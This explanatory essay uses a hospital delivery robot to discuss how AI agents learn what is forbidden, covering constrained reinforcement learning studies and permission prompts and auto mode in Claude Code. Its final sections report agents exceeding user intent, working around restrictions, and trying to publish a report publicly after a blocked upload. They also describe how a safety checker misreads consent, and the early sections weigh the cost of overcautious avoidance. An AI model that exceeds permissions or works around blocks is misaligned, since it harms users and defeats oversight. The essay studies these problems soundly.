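Listing every route that might be permitted takes too long in a large building. For a grid of 100 cells with 40 carpets, the researchers gave the program five seconds to list as many routes as it could, then had it choose questions based on the incomplete list. Of the methods they tested, their more careful way of scoring questions still came closest to an ideal robot that already knew which carpets it could cross.

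If the ward is only dispreferred, the time lost by staying out adds up. Suppose the lift fails twice a month and ten deliveries take the 40-minute detour each time. The robot then wastes ten hours a month that one two-minute question might have saved.

Caution also deprives the robot of evidence. Its own detours provide no evidence about whether the ward is forbidden, because it would have taken them either way. Nobody gets the chance to stop it at the door or let it through, so p doesn't change. Unless the robot asks, or sees what staff do when they face a long detour, it can go on avoiding a harmless ward for years.

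*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) describes the same problem in an explorer that must be certain it can return safely. This explorer never enters the part of the map it would learn most from, while one with a slightly looser requirement does.

One way around this is to infer the safety of a place from its neighbours. The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a few states known to be safe and assumes that safety changes smoothly from one state to the next. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also have the agent expand its safe region step by step before it maximises reward inside it, and test this on simulated exploration of Mars. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for the slope of a hillside but not for hospital rules, which change abruptly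 at a doorway, so a robot learns nothing about a room by driving safely along the corridor outside it.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) instead mixes a policy known to be safe with a more exploratory one, using pessimistic estimates of the costs to set the proportions. If the ward sister allows one entry in twenty trips, the robot could take an untested route on one trip in twenty and stay within the limit even if that route always went through the ward. If the rule is "never enter", the robot can't safely take such a route on any trip.

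People can also make the question unnecessary by changing the environment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) proposes this as a complement to learning from feedback. In the hospital, they might fit the ward with a door that the robot can't open, although this would also keep it out in an emergency.

### Are there enough demonstrations?

A cautious robot would benefit from knowing whether its caution reflects a real rule or a shortage of data. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that lets the user choose a confidence level λ, then learns a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability at least λ.

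The method can be understood through the share φ of people who would call a given route safe. The robot doesn't know φ, so it keeps a probability distribution over it, built from how closely the route resembles each of the experts' routes. It then acts on a cautious estimate φ*, the highest value that satisfies

P(φ ≥ φ*) ≥ λ

Suppose, as a simplification, that the robot starts with every value of φ equally likely, and each similar demonstration counts as one person calling the route safe. At 90 per cent confidence, φ* is 0.10 with no similar demonstrations, 0.32 with one, 0.81 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. If the user requires 99 per cent confidence, φ* is only 0.66 with ten demonstrations. The learned constraint is therefore strict when there are few demonstrations or λ is high.

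To check whether it has enough data, the program trains a policy under the learned constraint and compares the policy's reward with a target. If the reward is too low, the user collects more demonstrations, which usually loosens the constraint, and the program tries again.

In seven simulated tasks, including two based on recordings of real motorway traffic, the method generally broke the true constraints less often and earned more reward than four others. With the confidence level λ set at 70 per cent, it broke the constraint on fewer than 30 per cent of runs in all but one of the five simulated robot tasks. Subramanian and colleagues take this as agreement with the chosen confidence, but that confidence is the chance that the learned constraint is strict enough, not the share of runs that obey the true one.

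In another test, raising λ from 30 to 90 per cent with 150 demonstrations reduced both violations and reward. With λ fixed at 80 per cent, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward. The user can therefore get more safety by either supplying more data or accepting worse performance.

The check has a limitation in the hospital. If staff always walk around the ward, more demonstrations don't change the zero count for routes through it, and φ* for those routes stays at 0.10. If the target requires going through the ward, the program will keep requesting more data. A more useful message would specify the missing demonstration, here one from a day when the detour takes 40 minutes.

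The method also assumes a known reward and experts who never make mistakes, and the researchers say it can't guarantee zero violations. Ninety per cent confidence is far too low for a ward where one visit could kill someone.

### Asking about simulated trips

If p is 5 per cent, the figures above give an average loss of about 510 minutes for driving into the ward to see whether anyone objects, compared with two minutes for asking a question.

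Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have the agent imagine the trip instead. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment behaves. It then uses the model to create short pieces of behaviour, asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and trains a reward model on the labels. It looks for four kinds of behaviour:

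- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- behaviour that the reward model rates highly, in case the rating is wrong
- behaviour that it rates as very bad, so that the person sees enough unsafe examples
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled

The second kind matters for the ward. If the robot has wrongly concluded that it may enter, the imagined trip it rates highest will go through the ward, and a nurse can correct the mistake before any real trolley moves.

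In a simulated navigation task, the agent trained in one corner of a map and had to avoid a trap near the opposite corner. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Agents that asked only about places they had reached didn't learn to recognise a single unsafe state, and they failed 75 per cent of the time when they later started near the trap. The researchers had designed the task so that those agents would hardly ever see the trap in training. When the test started from the same corner as the training, ReQueST performed no better than those agents, and sometimes worse.

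The imagined trips also have to make sense to the person. ReQueST has a setting that balances how realistic the trips are against how informative they are. In the navigation task, it worked only when it could propose positions the agent couldn't have reached in one step. In a car-racing game, unrealistic clips were hard to interpret, and strictly realistic ones worked best. A robot asking about the ward faces the same tradeoff, because asking about a 100-minute detour is the most informative way to learn whether the ward is forbidden, but such a detour is also the hardest to believe.

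The experiments used simulated users, who always labelled correctly. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the safety argument, which is that collecting data for the model of the environment by random exploration may lead the agent into unsafe states. They suggest using safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead. A hospital could probably build its simulation from floor plans.

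Like the other reward models described earlier, ReQueST turns "unsafe" into a finite penalty. In the navigation task, "unsafe" meant a reward of −10 and "good" a reward of 1, so an agent would cross the trap for eleven extra steps at the goal. Yet the researchers motivate the method with this kind of question. They imagine two people, one who judges acts by their consequences and one who follows moral rules. The two give the same labels in everyday situations and disagree only in rare dilemmas, so ReQueST should create the dilemmas. For the robot, ReQueST would simulate two trips with urgent blood while the lift is out, one through the ward and one by a 40-minute detour. The nurse would need to choose between them instead of labelling each one.

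### Permission prompts in language-model agents

Agents built on language models now face these choices many times an hour. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code run commands on a person's computer. Until recently, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file, which meant stopping often, even for routine steps.

People soon stop reading such questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working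 on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to look carefully.

These figures give a rough estimate of how strong an approval is as evidence. If people approve 97 per cent of harmless commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, an approval divides the odds that a command is dangerous by only 1.1, while a refusal multiplies them by about 4.5. A yes from an attentive nurse is more informative than a no, but a yes from an inattentive user is nearly worthless as evidence.

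An unnecessary question therefore takes time and can also make later answers less reliable. The thresholds above assume k is fixed, so an agent that uses them will ask too often. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a simulation that assumes people become more willing to approve with each prompt, found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

The wording of the prompts adds to the problem. Most prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A user who approves a familiar-looking installation script also approves whatever code is inside it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic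 approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge by. Some cases fell into both groups.

People object more readily when a question is about something they understand. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. A nurse might likewise pay more attention to one question about a whole trip than to a separate question at each door.

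An agent that learns from approvals should be especially careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep working rather than from growing trust. An agent that counted fifty quick approvals as fifty independent permissions would become almost certain that nothing was forbidden.

### When a program decides instead of the user

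In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on several plans. A second model checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as too dangerous. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands the testers had seen. Edits to files inside the project skip this check because the user can review them through version control. In the terms used for the robot, F is small for a mistake that is easy to undo, so acting without asking is reasonable even when p is fairly high.

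The checker mostly has trouble judging consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a nurse who tells the robot to hurry hasn't given it permission to go through the ward.

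Auto mode has two kinds of rule, which resemble dispreferred and forbidden states. The agent may break an ordinary blocking rule if the user has clearly authorised the action. Under a "hard deny" rule, the checker should never approve the action, even if the user asks for it. By default, these rules cover sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so the action is forbidden to the agent but not to the user.

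Someone wrote each of these rules and chose its type in advance. An instruction given in passing, such as "don't touch the old branches", has no assigned type. The agent has to guess whether the user means "never" or "preferably not", and the approval figures don't measure how well it guesses.

Agents also have to interpret refusals. When a user denies a request, coding agents usually look for another way to finish the task. This is helpful if the user objected only to that step, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action. Participants in the study described agents that stayed within their permissions but still did more than anyone had asked. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site, but auto mode blocked it. In October 2026, Anthropic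 reported that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it hands the decision back to the user. Three attempts would be too many for the hospital robot. If a nurse turns it away from the main door of the ward, it should find out whether she objects to it using that door or to it entering the ward at all before it tries the side entrance.
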